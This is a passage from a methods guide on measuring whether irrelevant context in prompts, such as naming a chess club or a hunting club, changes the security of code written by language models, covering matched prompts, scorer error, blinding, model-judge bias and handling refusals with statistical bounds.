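A *mirror context* has the same structure as the suspect one but names another group or country, which helps narrow down the cause. To test whether the model is reacting to guns, a researcher can use a target-shooting club, which has guns but no dead animals, or a fishing club, which has dead animals but no guns. In politics, the mirror is often another country. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, for example, paired requests involving China with matching ones involving Russia.

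The researcher should also run one condition as two groups, with a random half of the chess-club requests labeled "chess 1" and the rest "chess 2". The two groups should have the same vulnerability rate apart from chance. Kaplan calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice on a laboratory scale. If the rates in a large sample are 18% for "chess 1" and 22% for "chess 2", something in the experiment is producing differences unrelated to the prompt, and the gap between chess and hunting may have the same source.

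Finally, a *positive control* is a change that is known to affect quality. If the experiment can't detect that change, its failure to find an effect of hunting means very little. Adding "write secure code" is not a very reliable positive control, though it is the obvious choice. Yu and colleagues found that a general security reminder raised the share of working, secure programs by only 1.3 points. Urmi and colleagues found that stronger security wording shifted the weaknesses in GPT-4o's code from high to low severity without consistently making them rarer.

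More specific instructions are a better choice. The web-application tasks in BaxBench come with an "oracle" reminder that names the vulnerabilities the developer expects and asks the model to avoid them. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) explains that BaxBench describes this reminder as unrealistic and uses it to estimate the best security that prompting alone can achieve. A control can also make the code worse. Wang and colleagues wrote four versions of each task, similar in length but different in clarity, and the vaguer versions led to less secure code.

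The positive control should not be too strong, because an experiment that detects a 12-point change might still miss a 4-point one. Kaplan addresses this by varying the dose, in his case the share of harmful training data. An evaluator of code could do the same by naming one, three or all of the expected vulnerabilities.

### Faulty pairs and how to repair them

The table lists some common faults. The added phrase goes at the end of an otherwise identical request.

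| Faulty pair | What else differs | Repaired pair |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) / "for a hunting club" | One prompt has a customer and the other has none | "for a chess club" / "for a hunting club" |
| "for a chess club" / "for a bank" | A bank needs stricter security | "for a bank in Leeds" / "for a bank in Lyon" |
| "for a beginner" / "for an expert" | A beginner may need simpler code | "for a beginner from Brazil" / "for a beginner from Spain" |
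| "for a chess club" / "for a hunting club that records gun licences" | Only one site stores sensitive data | "for a chess club that records phone numbers" / "for a hunting club that records phone numbers" |
| "for a chess club in London" / "for a hunting club in Texas" | Both the hobby and the place change | "for a chess club in Texas" / "for a hunting club in Texas" |
| "for our lovely chess club, please" / "for a hunting club" | The tone changes | "for our chess club, please" / "for our hunting club, please" |

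Some of these repairs change what a pair tests. The bank pair now tests the effect of the city, and the beginner pair tests the effect of nationality. A test of how the model treats beginners has to keep the requirements the same in both prompts, for example by stating in the specification that experienced programmers will maintain the code.

### Several wordings for each category

Even a perfectly matched pair tests only two phrases. "Hunting" also appears in "threat hunting" (searching a computer network for intruders), so it might evoke security associations that "deer-stalking" would not. To draw conclusions about hunters in general, the researcher needs to test several phrases for them. Psychologists call this *stimulus sampling*, and Wells and Windschitl (1999) explain that it is necessary whenever the members of a category might differ.

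Suppose the topic of hunting has no effect, but the wording of each phrase shifts the vulnerability rate up or down, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap between one hunting phrase and one chess phrase then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3 times the square root of 2) from wording alone. A gap of 4 points would be quite ordinary, even if we generated a million programs for each phrase.

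An analyst who considers only the randomness of the programs would miss this. With 2,000 programs per club, the standard error from that randomness is about 1.3 points, so any gap above roughly 2.6 points looks statistically significant. Under the assumptions above, more than half of experiments would produce such a gap by chance, instead of the intended 5%.

In 1973, Herbert Clark warned psychologists that they were making this error when they tested people on a particular list of words and drew conclusions about language in general. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that false alarms could, in extreme cases, be at least ten times as frequent as intended. Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that the problem was still common, and proposed a general solution.

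Their solution is to treat the stimuli as a *random factor*, meaning a sample from a larger set that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The context category is a *fixed factor*, because board games and hunting are exactly the two categories of interest. A statistical model that contains both types is a *mixed model*. For the clubs, a simple version is:

security score = overall average + effect of the category + effect of the task + the task's own response to the category + effect of the wording + noise

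The statistical model estimates how much results vary across wordings within each category and includes that variation in the uncertainty of the category's effect. With only one wording per category, it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the category.

The researcher can use more wordings without generating more programs. They could write ten phrases for hunters, such as "for a deer-stalking society" and "for a wildfowlers' association", and ten for players of board games, then generate one program per task with each phrase instead of ten with a single phrase. The total is still 2,000 programs per category, but the standard deviation that wording adds to the gap falls from 4.2 points to about 1.3.

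*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) distinguishes stimuli that are *crossed* with the condition from stimuli that are *nested* within it. In one of its examples, a computer alters each photographed face to look more white or more black, so every face appears in both conditions and is crossed. Faces in ordinary photographs are nested because each belongs to only one condition. "Deer-stalking society" is also nested, because it fits the hunting prompts but not the board-game prompts. Words around the hobby, such as "club", "society" and "association", can be crossed because they work equally well for chess and hunting. Any effect they have in both conditions then cancels out of the comparison.

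Rewording the task itself also helps, as long as the prompts for both clubs get the same rewording. Wang and colleagues made two variants of each prompt, one with different words and sentence structures and one with the requirements in a different order. Kaplan asked each of his main questions in six ways. He counts each question as the independent unit, because six paraphrases of one question tend to produce similar answers and provide less information than six separate questions.

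Testing one wording is enough if the conclusion is only about that wording. A company whose product always adds "for a hunting club" to the prompt needs to know how that phrase affects the code, and doesn't need to test similar phrases, such as ones about wildfowlers.

### Combining several attributes

A researcher who wants to test both the hobby and the country can use a *crossed design*, which includes all four combinations. Comparing only British chess players with American hunters wouldn't show which difference mattered. Suppose the vulnerability rates are 20% for chess and 24% for hunting in Britain, and 22% for chess and 34% for hunting in the United States. Hunting then adds 4 percentage points in Britain and 12 in the United States. Starting from British chess players and changing one attribute at a time would show an increase of 4 points for hunting and 2 for the country, but would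 miss the large effect of combining them.

CrowdStrike's 121 combinations appear to be mostly a crossed design. Twelve customer options (eleven general customers and a blank) combined with nine political or geographical options (eight phrases and a blank) make 108 combinations, and thirteen named organisations without such a phrase would make up the rest. The crossed design allows Tibet to be compared with the United States across many kinds of customer.

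The number of combinations grows quickly, and some of them make little sense. A prompt about a healthcare provider run by the Islamic State could produce strange code because the scenario is so odd. Dafoe and colleagues describe the same limit in surveys, where adding details makes a scenario harder to believe. With many attributes, the researcher can draw a random combination for each request, as political scientists do in *conjoint* experiments, after excluding the absurd ones.

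### Where to put the context

The same words can also reach a model from outside the system prompt and the user's request. A chat assistant may have stored them in its memory during an earlier conversation. A coding agent, which reads and edits files by itself, may find them in the *repository*, the folder that holds a project's code and documentation. An effect found in one place may not exist in another, so the researcher should choose the place that matches the real use, or test every club in every place. The format within one place can also matter, and Gupta and colleagues chose theirs because it drew the most references to the user's background.

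Testing the effect of memory is fairly simple if the researcher controls the whole prompt. They can insert a short profile where the product would normally put its stored facts, and change only the club between conditions. In a finished chat product, the researcher can't see what else the memory contains, so they should use a fresh account for each condition.

Repositories are harder to match because they are long and full of names. Yu and colleagues moved a *safeguard*, project code that enforces security, to different positions in the material they gave the model. Putting it in the middle lowered security by 0.6 points when the material was 4,000 tokens long, but by 5.9 points at 64,000 tokens. The club's name should therefore appear in the same position in both versions of the repository. A single mention in a long file may also have less effect than the same words in the system prompt.

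Function names need particular care. When Yu and colleagues gave the safeguard a neutral name throughout the repository, security fell by 3.1 points, which suggests that the models partly recognise such code by its name. If the researcher changes "check_permission" to "check_hunter" in only one version, the hunting-club code could get worse because the model has lost a useful clue. It is safer to put the club's name in the project description and page titles and leave function names unchanged.

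An agent also chooses which files to open. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested found the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs, and an agent could similarly never open the file that mentions the club. The researcher should record whether each run opened that file, but still compare all the hunting-club runs with all the chess-club runs. The agent decides what to read partly based on what it has already seen, so the runs in which it found the club's name are not a random sample.

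## Scoring code so that a score means the same in every context

Meredith's condition requires that two equally good programs have the same chance of a good score, whichever club they are for. Existing scorers make enough mistakes that the researcher has to check whether a scorer meets the condition.

### How errors change the measured gap

A scorer's *sensitivity* is the share of vulnerable programs that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of secure programs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together they determine the vulnerability rate that the researcher sees:

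observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the vulnerable programs that the scorer catches, and the second is the false alarms.

Suppose the true rates are 20% for the chess club and 24% for the hunting club, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 for both. For chess, it correctly flags 14% of all programs and wrongly flags another 8%, for an observed rate of 22%. For hunting, the figures are 16.8% and 7.6%, for a total of 24.4%. The observed gap is therefore 2.4 points, while the true gap is 4. When the error rates are the same in both contexts, the true gap is always multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, but it still has the correct sign.

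Now suppose the true rate is 20% for both clubs, but specificity falls to 0.85 for hunting. The chess rate is still 22%. For hunting, the scorer correctly flags the same 14% of programs but wrongly flags another 12%, so the observed rate is 26%. The scorer creates a 4-point gap between two equally good sets of programs.

False alarms matter more than misses in this example because most of the programs are secure. A 5-point drop in specificity raises the observed rate by 4 points, while a 5-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by only 1 point.

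### Unit tests and exploits

Context can affect whether a program passes a unit test if the test requires something that the task didn't specify. For example, a test that checks for the heading "Members' photos" would fail a good program for a hunting club that calls the page "Trophy gallery".

Flawed tests are common. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 185 Python tasks with audited tests. Of the 138 tasks in the first batch, 28 had tests that required behaviour the description didn't mention, and 59 had tests that a wrong program could pass. The researchers repaired the tests and regraded the existing programs, which changed 9% of the verdicts. The average pass rate barely changed (from 91.0% to 91.2%), because about as many programs gained a pass as lost one. But the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points, so flawed tests can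 badly distort a comparison even when they barely affect the average.

Even the repaired tests miss some faults. Siddeeq and colleagues planted small faults in correct solutions, and their grading tests caught 74.8% of them. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some of the planted changes may have been harmless.

An *exploit* is a scripted attack on the running program. BaxBench runs each web application in an isolated environment and counts it as insecure if at least one exploit succeeds. A successful exploit is very strong evidence of a vulnerability, so specificity should be close to 1. With perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.7, a true gap of 4 points would appear as 2.8.

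A failed attack doesn't necessarily mean that a program is secure. If a prompt that mentions a hunting club leads the model to put the upload form at "/trophies" rather than "/photos", a script that attacks "/photos" will miss the form and count the program as secure. The task should therefore specify the addresses. Missing results are also a problem, because an application that doesn't start can't be attacked.

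### Static analysers

Static analysers scan source code and return a list of alerts, and researchers often count a program as vulnerable if it triggers at least one. Semgrep, which is widely used, matches code against a set of patterns. Bandit runs security checks on the structure of Python programs, while CodeQL stores the code in a database and traces how data moves through it. All three are fast and inexpensive to run, but recent measurements of their accuracy are discouraging.

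In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for three Python benchmarks. For the programs that worked, they compared Semgrep and Bandit alerts with each benchmark's own security measure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) checked Semgrep and CodeQL against hand labels for 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o.

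Both studies report *recall*, another name for sensitivity, and *precision*, the share of flagged programs that are actually vulnerable. Specificity can be calculated from these two figures and the share of all programs that are vulnerable. The table's first three rows cover programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and the last two cover the hand-labelled programs. The last column assumes that error rates are the same in both contexts.

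| Programs and measure of true security | Precision | Vulnerable programs flagged (recall) | Secure programs flagged | How a true 4-point gap would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, attacks | 38.6% | 32% | 36% | −0.1 points |
| SecEvalPlus, security tests | 75.0% | 4% | 2% | 0.1 points |
| RiskyPy, model judge | 47.6% | 94% | 86% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4o programs, hand labels (Semgrep) | 52% | 54% | 32% | 0.9 points |
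| GPT-4o programs, hand labels (CodeQL) | 67% | 34% | 11% | 0.9 points |

On BaxBench, the analysers flagged 57 of the 166 working applications, and attacks succeeded against 22 of those 57 (38.6%). Attacks succeeded against 41.0% of all the working applications, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable than working applications overall. Part of the reason is that a Semgrep rule flags a network setting that BaxBench requires. Researchers could switch that rule off, but there is no such easy fix for SecEvalPlus, where the analysers missed about 96% of the programs that failed the security tests. On RiskyPy, they flagged nearly every program, secure or not, which is less surprising because its designers selected tasks whose solutions trigger alerts.

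The measures of true security are also imperfect. Some of the "false alarms" on BaxBench may be real weaknesses that its attacks didn't test for, the RiskyPy figures depend on a model judge, and the hand labels cover only one named weakness per program. Still, all five rows suggest that an analyser alone would probably miss a 4-point gap.

The hand-labelled programs also show that a total can be misleading. Semgrep classified 60% of them as secure, close to the true figure of 61%, but only 65% of its individual classifications were correct. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, which might not happen in another context.

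Most analyser rules ignore comments and page titles, so the word "hunting" will rarely trigger an alert by itself. The bigger risk is that the context changes which language or libraries the model chooses. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) describes an experiment with 400 AI-written web applications, in which static analysis reported an average of 7.0 findings per application in Python but 0.6 in PHP. The difference arose partly because the PHP analyser found very little and no tool checked PHP packages for known vulnerabilities. If a tenth of the hunting-club applications switched from Python to PHP, the average would fall by about 0.6 findings, even if the code were equally secure.

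Andročec argues that running the same analysers on every application holds their bias constant. This is plausible if the prompts don't change what kind of code the analysers receive, but these prompts did. The security instructions roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, which increased the number of serious published warnings about those packages. Andročec measured this side effect and adjusted for it, which would not have been possible from the totals alone.

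Switching analysers doesn't necessarily solve the language problem. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) found that CodeQL missed some weaknesses in Go programs, so they wrote an extra script and checked all the code by hand. In the club experiment, the researcher can avoid much of this problem by specifying the language and framework in every prompt.

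Some systems use a language model to separate real alerts from false ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which itself tests how models respond to true and false alerts, cites research in which this filtering removed most false alarms but risked discarding real vulnerabilities. The language model also reads names and comments, so the club's name can now affect the result directly.

### Maintainability measures

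A *maintainability index* combines counts from source code, such as its length and number of branches, into one number. Siddeeq and colleagues kept the counts separate because they saw no justified way to weight them. They measured style violations per 100 lines and *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through the code.

These measures can change for reasons unrelated to how easy the code is to maintain. A variable named "wildfowlers_association_members" may push a line past the style checker's length limit, and text that a persona prompt adds around the code can distort line counts. Replacing the club's name with a neutral word and then running every program through the same automatic formatter removes some of these differences.

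Other changes are real but hard to interpret. When Siddeeq and colleagues asked for secure code, all seven models wrote longer programs with more branches, and some of those branches may be useful input checks.

### Human reviewers

People can spot flaws that match no pattern, but they often disagree. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced software engineers to label the same 50 programs as secure or insecure. The engineers agreed on only 33. One called 30 programs secure and the other called 17 secure. If the first had reviewed these 50 programs as the chess club's code and the second had reviewed the same 50 as the hunting club's, the vulnerability rates would have been 40% and 66%. Each reviewer should therefore get equal numbers of programs from both clubs, in random order.

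Reviewers agree more when the question is narrower. Firouzi and Ghafari had reviewers look for one named weakness in each program, and report an agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two engineers, who looked for any exploitable vulnerability, had an agreement of 0.36. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked a vaguer question. Five people sorted code samples into clearly ready for production, clearly not ready and borderline, and their agreement was 0.28 on a similar scale. The drawback of the narrow question is that reviewers ignore every other weakness.

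### Model judges

A model judge reads the task and the program and returns a verdict or a score. It is much cheaper than a human reviewer, but it sees anything in the program that might reveal the context.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, made superficial changes to programs already known to be correct or incorrect, such as adding a comment like "I'm new to coding". In Python, this made GPT-4o a stricter judge, lowering its accuracy on correct programs from 84.7% to 79.6% and raising it on incorrect ones from 63.1% to 71.0%. At these rates, if 20% of programs were faulty, GPT-4o would report 24.9% of them as faulty without the comment and 30.5% with it, although the code is the same.

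GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges differ a lot. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues tested four judges on programs from a programming contest in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026). They made edits that couldn't change what a program does, such as adding a comment, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The DeepSeek judge was the best at predicting which programs the contest had accepted, but its score fell by more than 0.05 after 27 of 180 edits. The Claude judge was the worst at predicting acceptance, but had only 1 such drop in 129 edits. A judge's consistency can therefore matter more than its accuracy for comparing contexts.

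The judge's prompt can also affect its accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had a GPT-based judge choose the better of two sets of unit tests. Its accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when they added a distracting cue to its prompt without changing the candidates. So the judge's prompt shouldn't include the original request with the club's name. It should still describe the task, because Amin and colleagues found that judges were better at recognising accepted programs when given the full problem statement instead of just its identifier. The researcher can give the judge the task text with the customer phrase removed.

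Judges should see neither the name of the model that wrote the code nor the irrelevant context in its prompt. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) hides the model's name but gives its judges the original task prompt. This suits a comparison of models, but in the club experiment the prompt would reveal the club.

A judge's earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. Temkit found that a history of mostly "no" or mostly "yes" answers shifted the next verdict in the same direction, by about five percentage points on average. The effect was largest for code review, and five earlier answers had as much influence as fifty. The judge should therefore score each program in a new conversation. Basic automatic checks are also worth running first, because the judge in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) accepted some programs that weren't valid code.

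### Hiding the context from the scorer

*Blinding* means removing anything that reveals to the scorer which context a program belongs to. It is mainly useful for human reviewers and model judges. Tests and exploits should run on the original programs, and analysers usually should too. Bandit, for example, finds some passwords in code by looking for variables with names like "password", so it would miss those passwords if the researcher renamed every variable.

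The researcher edits copies of the code, starting with the comments, which often repeat the request, and then moving on to the names of functions and variables. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced such names with placeholders like "func0" and "var0". They kept any names that could affect how the program runs, and checked that the program's structure was otherwise identical.

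When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random letters, the models they tested generally understood the code less well. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, became worse at recognising incorrect Python programs, with accuracy falling from 63.5% to 51.8%. Replacing only the revealing words, so that "hunter_login" and "chess_login" both become "member_login", is less disruptive than replacing every name. Whatever the method, the researcher should apply it to both clubs' programs, because cleaning only the hunting-club programs could create a new gap between the two sets of scores.

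Text inside the program, such as page titles and web addresses, takes the most care to change. If the code refers to a database table called "hunters" in six places, all six have to change together. Some of this text is itself a vulnerability, so it should be reworded but not removed. For example, a password "hunting2026" written into the code should become "club2026". The same applies to a comment in the web page that shows visitors the administrator's password.

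The researcher can check that cleaning did not change the code's behaviour by running the same tests and exploits on the original and the cleaned copy. If the results differ, the cleaning broke something, unless the program's results vary from run to run.

The last check is whether anyone can still tell which club each program came from. If a reader sees 200 cleaned programs, half from each club, guessing will usually get between 43% and 57% right. The researcher could also train a *classifier*, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to look for subtler clues. It should be trained on 160 of the tasks and tested on the other 40, so that it can't rely on having seen programs for the same tasks.

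The classifier can beat chance even when the blinding worked. If the model leaves out the file check more often for hunters, the missing check is a clue to the club, and removing that clue would remove the effect under study. The researcher should look at what the classifier relied on. If it was the word "trophy", the programs need more cleaning.

### Testing the scorer for DIF

A scorer can show differential item functioning (DIF), just as a test question can, if it systematically gives different scores to programs of the same true quality depending on the context they were written in. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) addresses the same problem in software that schools use to mark essays.

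An easy first test is to take one program, make two copies that differ only in the club's name, one for a chess club and one for a hunting club, and score both. Any consistent difference over many programs must come from the scorer. However, this test only detects whether the scorer reacts to the name, not whether it makes more mistakes on the kinds of code that the model tends to write for hunters.

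To check whether the scorer is equally accurate for both clubs, the researcher needs a sample of programs from each and a better method for finding their true quality, such as exploits combined with expert review. The experts shouldn't know which club a program came from or how the scorer judged it. The sample must include programs that the scorer passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed vulnerabilities. The researcher then compares the clubs on the share of vulnerable programs that the scorer flagged (sensitivity) and the share of secure programs that it passed (specificity). *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes a similar standard for essays, called *equal opportunity*, under which students who deserve a high score should be equally likely to get one in every group.

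Overall accuracy can't replace this comparison, even if the researcher calculates it for each club. Suppose 20% of programs are vulnerable in both contexts. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the scorer classifies 86% of the chess programs correctly and flags 22% as vulnerable. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.85, it also classifies 86% of the hunting programs correctly but flags 30% as vulnerable. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the scorer's errors. Similarly, with the "I'm new to coding" comment, GPT-4o's average accuracy over correct and incorrect Python programs rose slightly, from 73.9% to 75.3%, even as its verdicts became harsher.

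The number of labels needed depends on the smallest shift that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.9 to 0.85, the researcher needs about 680 secure programs per club. If 80% of programs are secure, this means labelling about 850 per club, or 1,700 in total. The sample would also contain about 170 vulnerable programs per club, enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.7 to about 0.55. These figures assume that the programs are independent, so the researcher should spread the labels over all 200 tasks and may still need more labels.

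Published checks are much smaller. Lunghi and colleagues compared their RiskyPy judge with human labels on 50 programs, and CrowdStrike checked its model judge against 85 human labels. Checks this small can detect a very poor judge, but not a modest difference in a judge's accuracy between contexts. With 25 labels per club, about 20 of them for secure programs, the difference in specificity would have a standard error of about 10 points, which is twice the shift in the example.

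It might seem possible to avoid labels by using several scorers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates the quality of each text and the severity of each rater at the same time. For a verdict of "secure" or "vulnerable", a version with an extra term for context would be:

logit P(verdict "secure") = quality of the program − severity of the scorer − extra severity of the scorer in the context

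Researchers have studied such differences outside programming. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used 110,571 model calls to have every judge score every essay repeatedly, and tested whether the judges worked differently for different groups. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) measured how much each rater's scoring varied with the classroom scenario, and found that the human raters varied more than the machines.

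This method can show that one judge is harsher on hunters than the other judges are, but not that all of them are too harsh, because a bias they all share lowers scores just as worse code would. Only labels from outside the group of judges can distinguish shared bias from worse code.

If the labels do reveal different error rates, the researcher can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

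In the second example at the start, this correction turns the observed 22% and 26% back into 20% for both clubs. But the division magnifies random error, by a factor of about 1.7 when the denominator is 0.6. With Semgrep's error rates on the hand-labelled programs, the factor would be more than 4. With the BaxBench error rates, the denominator is so close to zero that the correction is useless.

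## Refusals, broken programs and other missing results

If a researcher sends the same 200 tasks for both clubs, the two sets of requests are equally hard. But the resulting programs may not be comparable, because the model may refuse some of the hunting-club requests or answer them with code that doesn't run.

Economists studying job training have met this problem. *Nonparametric Estimation of Truncated Conditional Expectation Functions* (2021) describes how Lee (2009) estimated the effect of a training programme on wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. If training helps some people who would otherwise be unemployed get low-paid jobs, the average observed wage can fall even though nobody's pay went down. Random assignment makes the trained and untrained groups comparable, but the employed people in one group may still differ from those in the other.

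Suppose in the club experiment the model answers all 2,000 chess-club requests, and 400 of the programs (20%) are vulnerable. It refuses 400 of the 2,000 hunting-club requests, and 384 of the 1,600 programs it does write (24%) are vulnerable. Gupta and colleagues showed that losses of this size are realistic.

The gap is 4 points, as before. But suppose all the refusals fall on 40 tasks that are easy to do securely, and only 5% of the chess-club programs for those tasks are vulnerable. On the other 160 tasks, the chess-club rate is 380 out of 1,600, or 23.75%, against 24% for the hunting club. Almost the whole gap arose because the chess-club rate included the easy tasks and the hunting-club rate did not.

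### Bounds on the missing programs

Without the breakdown by task, the researcher can still work out how much the refusals could matter. If all 400 refused requests would have produced secure programs, the hunting-club rate over all requests would be 384 out of 2,000, or 19.2%. If all would have produced vulnerable ones, it would be 784 out of 2,000, or 39.2%. The chess-club rate is 20%, so the effect of the hunting club lies between −0.8 and +19.2 percentage points, and the researcher can't tell whether it raises or lowers the rate.

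These are *worst-case bounds*, which require no assumption about why the model refused. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom, 2026) credits Horowitz and Manski with early work on them.

It also helps to calculate what would make the effect disappear. The two clubs would have equal vulnerability rates if 16 of the 400 refused programs, or 4%, had been written and were vulnerable. To judge whether 4% is plausible, we can look at the chess-club programs for the same tasks. If 30% of those are vulnerable, 4% is hard to believe, but if only 5% are, the hunting club may well have no effect.

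Lee's method answers a narrower question: what is the effect on requests that the model would answer in either context? For the hunting club, these are the 1,600 answered requests, with a vulnerability rate of 24%. Their chess-club counterparts are 1,600 of the 2,000 chess-club programs, but nobody knows which. The researcher therefore removes this share of the chess-club programs:

share to remove = 1 − (hunting-club answer rate / chess-club answer rate) = 1 − 0.8 / 1 = 20%

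If the 400 removed programs are exactly the vulnerable ones, the vulnerability rate among the remaining chess-club programs is 0%. If the removed programs are all secure, the rate is 400 out of 1,600, or 25%. The effect therefore lies between −1 and +24 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the model would answer any request for the chess club that it answers for the hunting club. That is certain here because it answered every chess-club request. If it had refused some of those too, each club might have caused refusals that the other would not, and the assumption could be false. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) notes that the assumption is sometimes doubtful and that many researchers find the bounds too wide to be informative.

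Bounds can still sometimes show whether an effect is positive or negative. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, the treated group had more missing results. On one task the estimated effect was −4.96, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34, so it was negative at both bounds. On another task the estimate was +0.77, but the bounds were −1.58 and +1.90, so the effect could have been negative or positive.

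Information about the tasks can narrow the bounds, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains. In the example with 40 refused tasks, the other 160 have no missing programs, so none need to be removed and the effect on those tasks is 0.25 points, apart from chance. When refusals are scattered over many tasks, the researcher can calculate bounds for each type of task and average them. Calculating separate bounds for every task is risky because each task has only ten programs per club, and Ferman and colleagues warn that the method can become unstable in very small groups.

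### Refusals in a real comparison of prompts

Urmi and colleagues counted how often each prompt produced code before analysing the security of that code. With the minimal system prompt, GPT-4o wrote 86 programs for the 424 tasks, and Bandit flagged 59 of them. With a more structured prompt that didn't mention security, it wrote 380 programs, and Bandit flagged 289. The number of flagged programs rose almost fivefold, but the flagged share rose only from 69% to 76%.

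Even that smaller increase is uncertain. Because 338 programs are missing, the share flagged across all tasks under the minimal prompt could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. Urmi and colleagues left this prompt out of their detailed analysis of GPT-4o's security weaknesses because so little code was available.

Their results for Llama 3.1-8B show how refusals can affect a more ordinary comparison. The table compares the structured prompt with a version that adds a request for secure code and a warning about malicious users. The last row gives worst-case bounds calculated from their counts.

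| Llama 3.1-8B, 424 tasks | Structured prompt | Prompt with security warning |
|---|---|---|
| No valid code | 51 | 150 |
| Programs flagged by Bandit | 279 | 176 |
| Flagged share of valid programs | 75% | 64% |
| Possible flagged share over all tasks | 66% to 78% | 42% to 77% |

The warning seems to make the code about 11 points safer, but it also nearly tripled the number of tasks without valid code, and the two ranges in the last row overlap. The model may have written safer code, or it may have declined the tasks where its code would have been least safe.

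### Reporting every outcome

Programs can also crash or fail their tests, so a single vulnerability rate leaves out much of what happened. Here is a fuller set of invented results for the clubs:

| Outcome | Chess club | Hunting club |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 400 |
| Does not run | 100 | 80 |
| Runs but fails tests | 300 | 270 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 320 | 300 |
| Works and is secure | 1,280 | 950 |
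| Total requests | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Among working programs, 24% are vulnerable for the hunting club and 20% for the chess club, so the hunting club seems to do 4 points worse. As a share of all requests, working but vulnerable programs make up 15% for the hunting club and 16% for the chess club, so by this measure the hunting club does 1 point better. Working, secure programs make up 47.5% of requests for the hunting club and 64% for the chess club, which puts the hunting club 16.5 points behind.

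All three comparisons are correct. For a developer about to install a working program, the 20% and 24% are the relevant chances that it is vulnerable. Someone estimating how many vulnerable programs will go into use needs the 16% and 15%. The 64% and 47.5% are the chances that a customer gets what they asked for.

Rates over all requests have the advantage that refusals can't make the two groups incomparable, because every request stays in the calculation. "Works and is secure" is usually the best main outcome, since a refusal or a broken program can't improve it. The researcher can then split it into three parts:

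works and is secure = share answered × share of answers that work × share of working programs that are secure

This is 100% × 80% × 80% = 64% for the chess club and 80% × 78.1% × 76% = 47.5% for the hunting club. If only the refusal rate had differed, the hunting club's result would have been 51.2%, so refusals explain most of the drop.

Yu and colleagues report a similar set of outcomes for each way of choosing which project code to show a model. Compared with showing only the file to be edited, one method, ProCC-Multi, raised the share of working programs from 56.9% to 65.1%. The share of all programs that worked and resisted the attack rose from 12.6% to 14.9%, and the share that worked but were exploitable rose from 44.3% to 50.2%. Among working programs, the exploitable share hardly changed (78% and 77%). The method could therefore appear to improve security, harm it or make no difference,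 depending on which of these results a reader saw.

Refusals need their own category. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities. They mention that Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, but they list no missing results for it, so they presumably counted those attempts as failures. If the word "hunting" in a prompt triggered such a filter, counting refusals as failures would make the model look worse at programming.

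### What to do with broken code

Because a program that does nothing is trivially secure, counting broken programs as secure rewards a model for leaving things out.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found this problem in methods meant to make AI-written code safer. One of them, PromSec, repeatedly rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no vulnerabilities. With GPT-3.5, it raised the share of programs that Bandit considered secure from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed all their tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed and had no alerts from any of three analysers fell from 32% to 24%. The researchers also inspected 63 programs by another model that had worked but were vulnerable before PromSec, and were broken but "secure" after it. In 92% of them, the vulnerable code had disappeared.

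Many studies therefore calculate vulnerability rates only among working programs. Ren (2026) argues in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* that calculating the rate over all programs mixes up coding ability and security. *DeepGuard* (2026) likewise says that using only working programs separates a model's knowledge of security from its general problem-solving ability.

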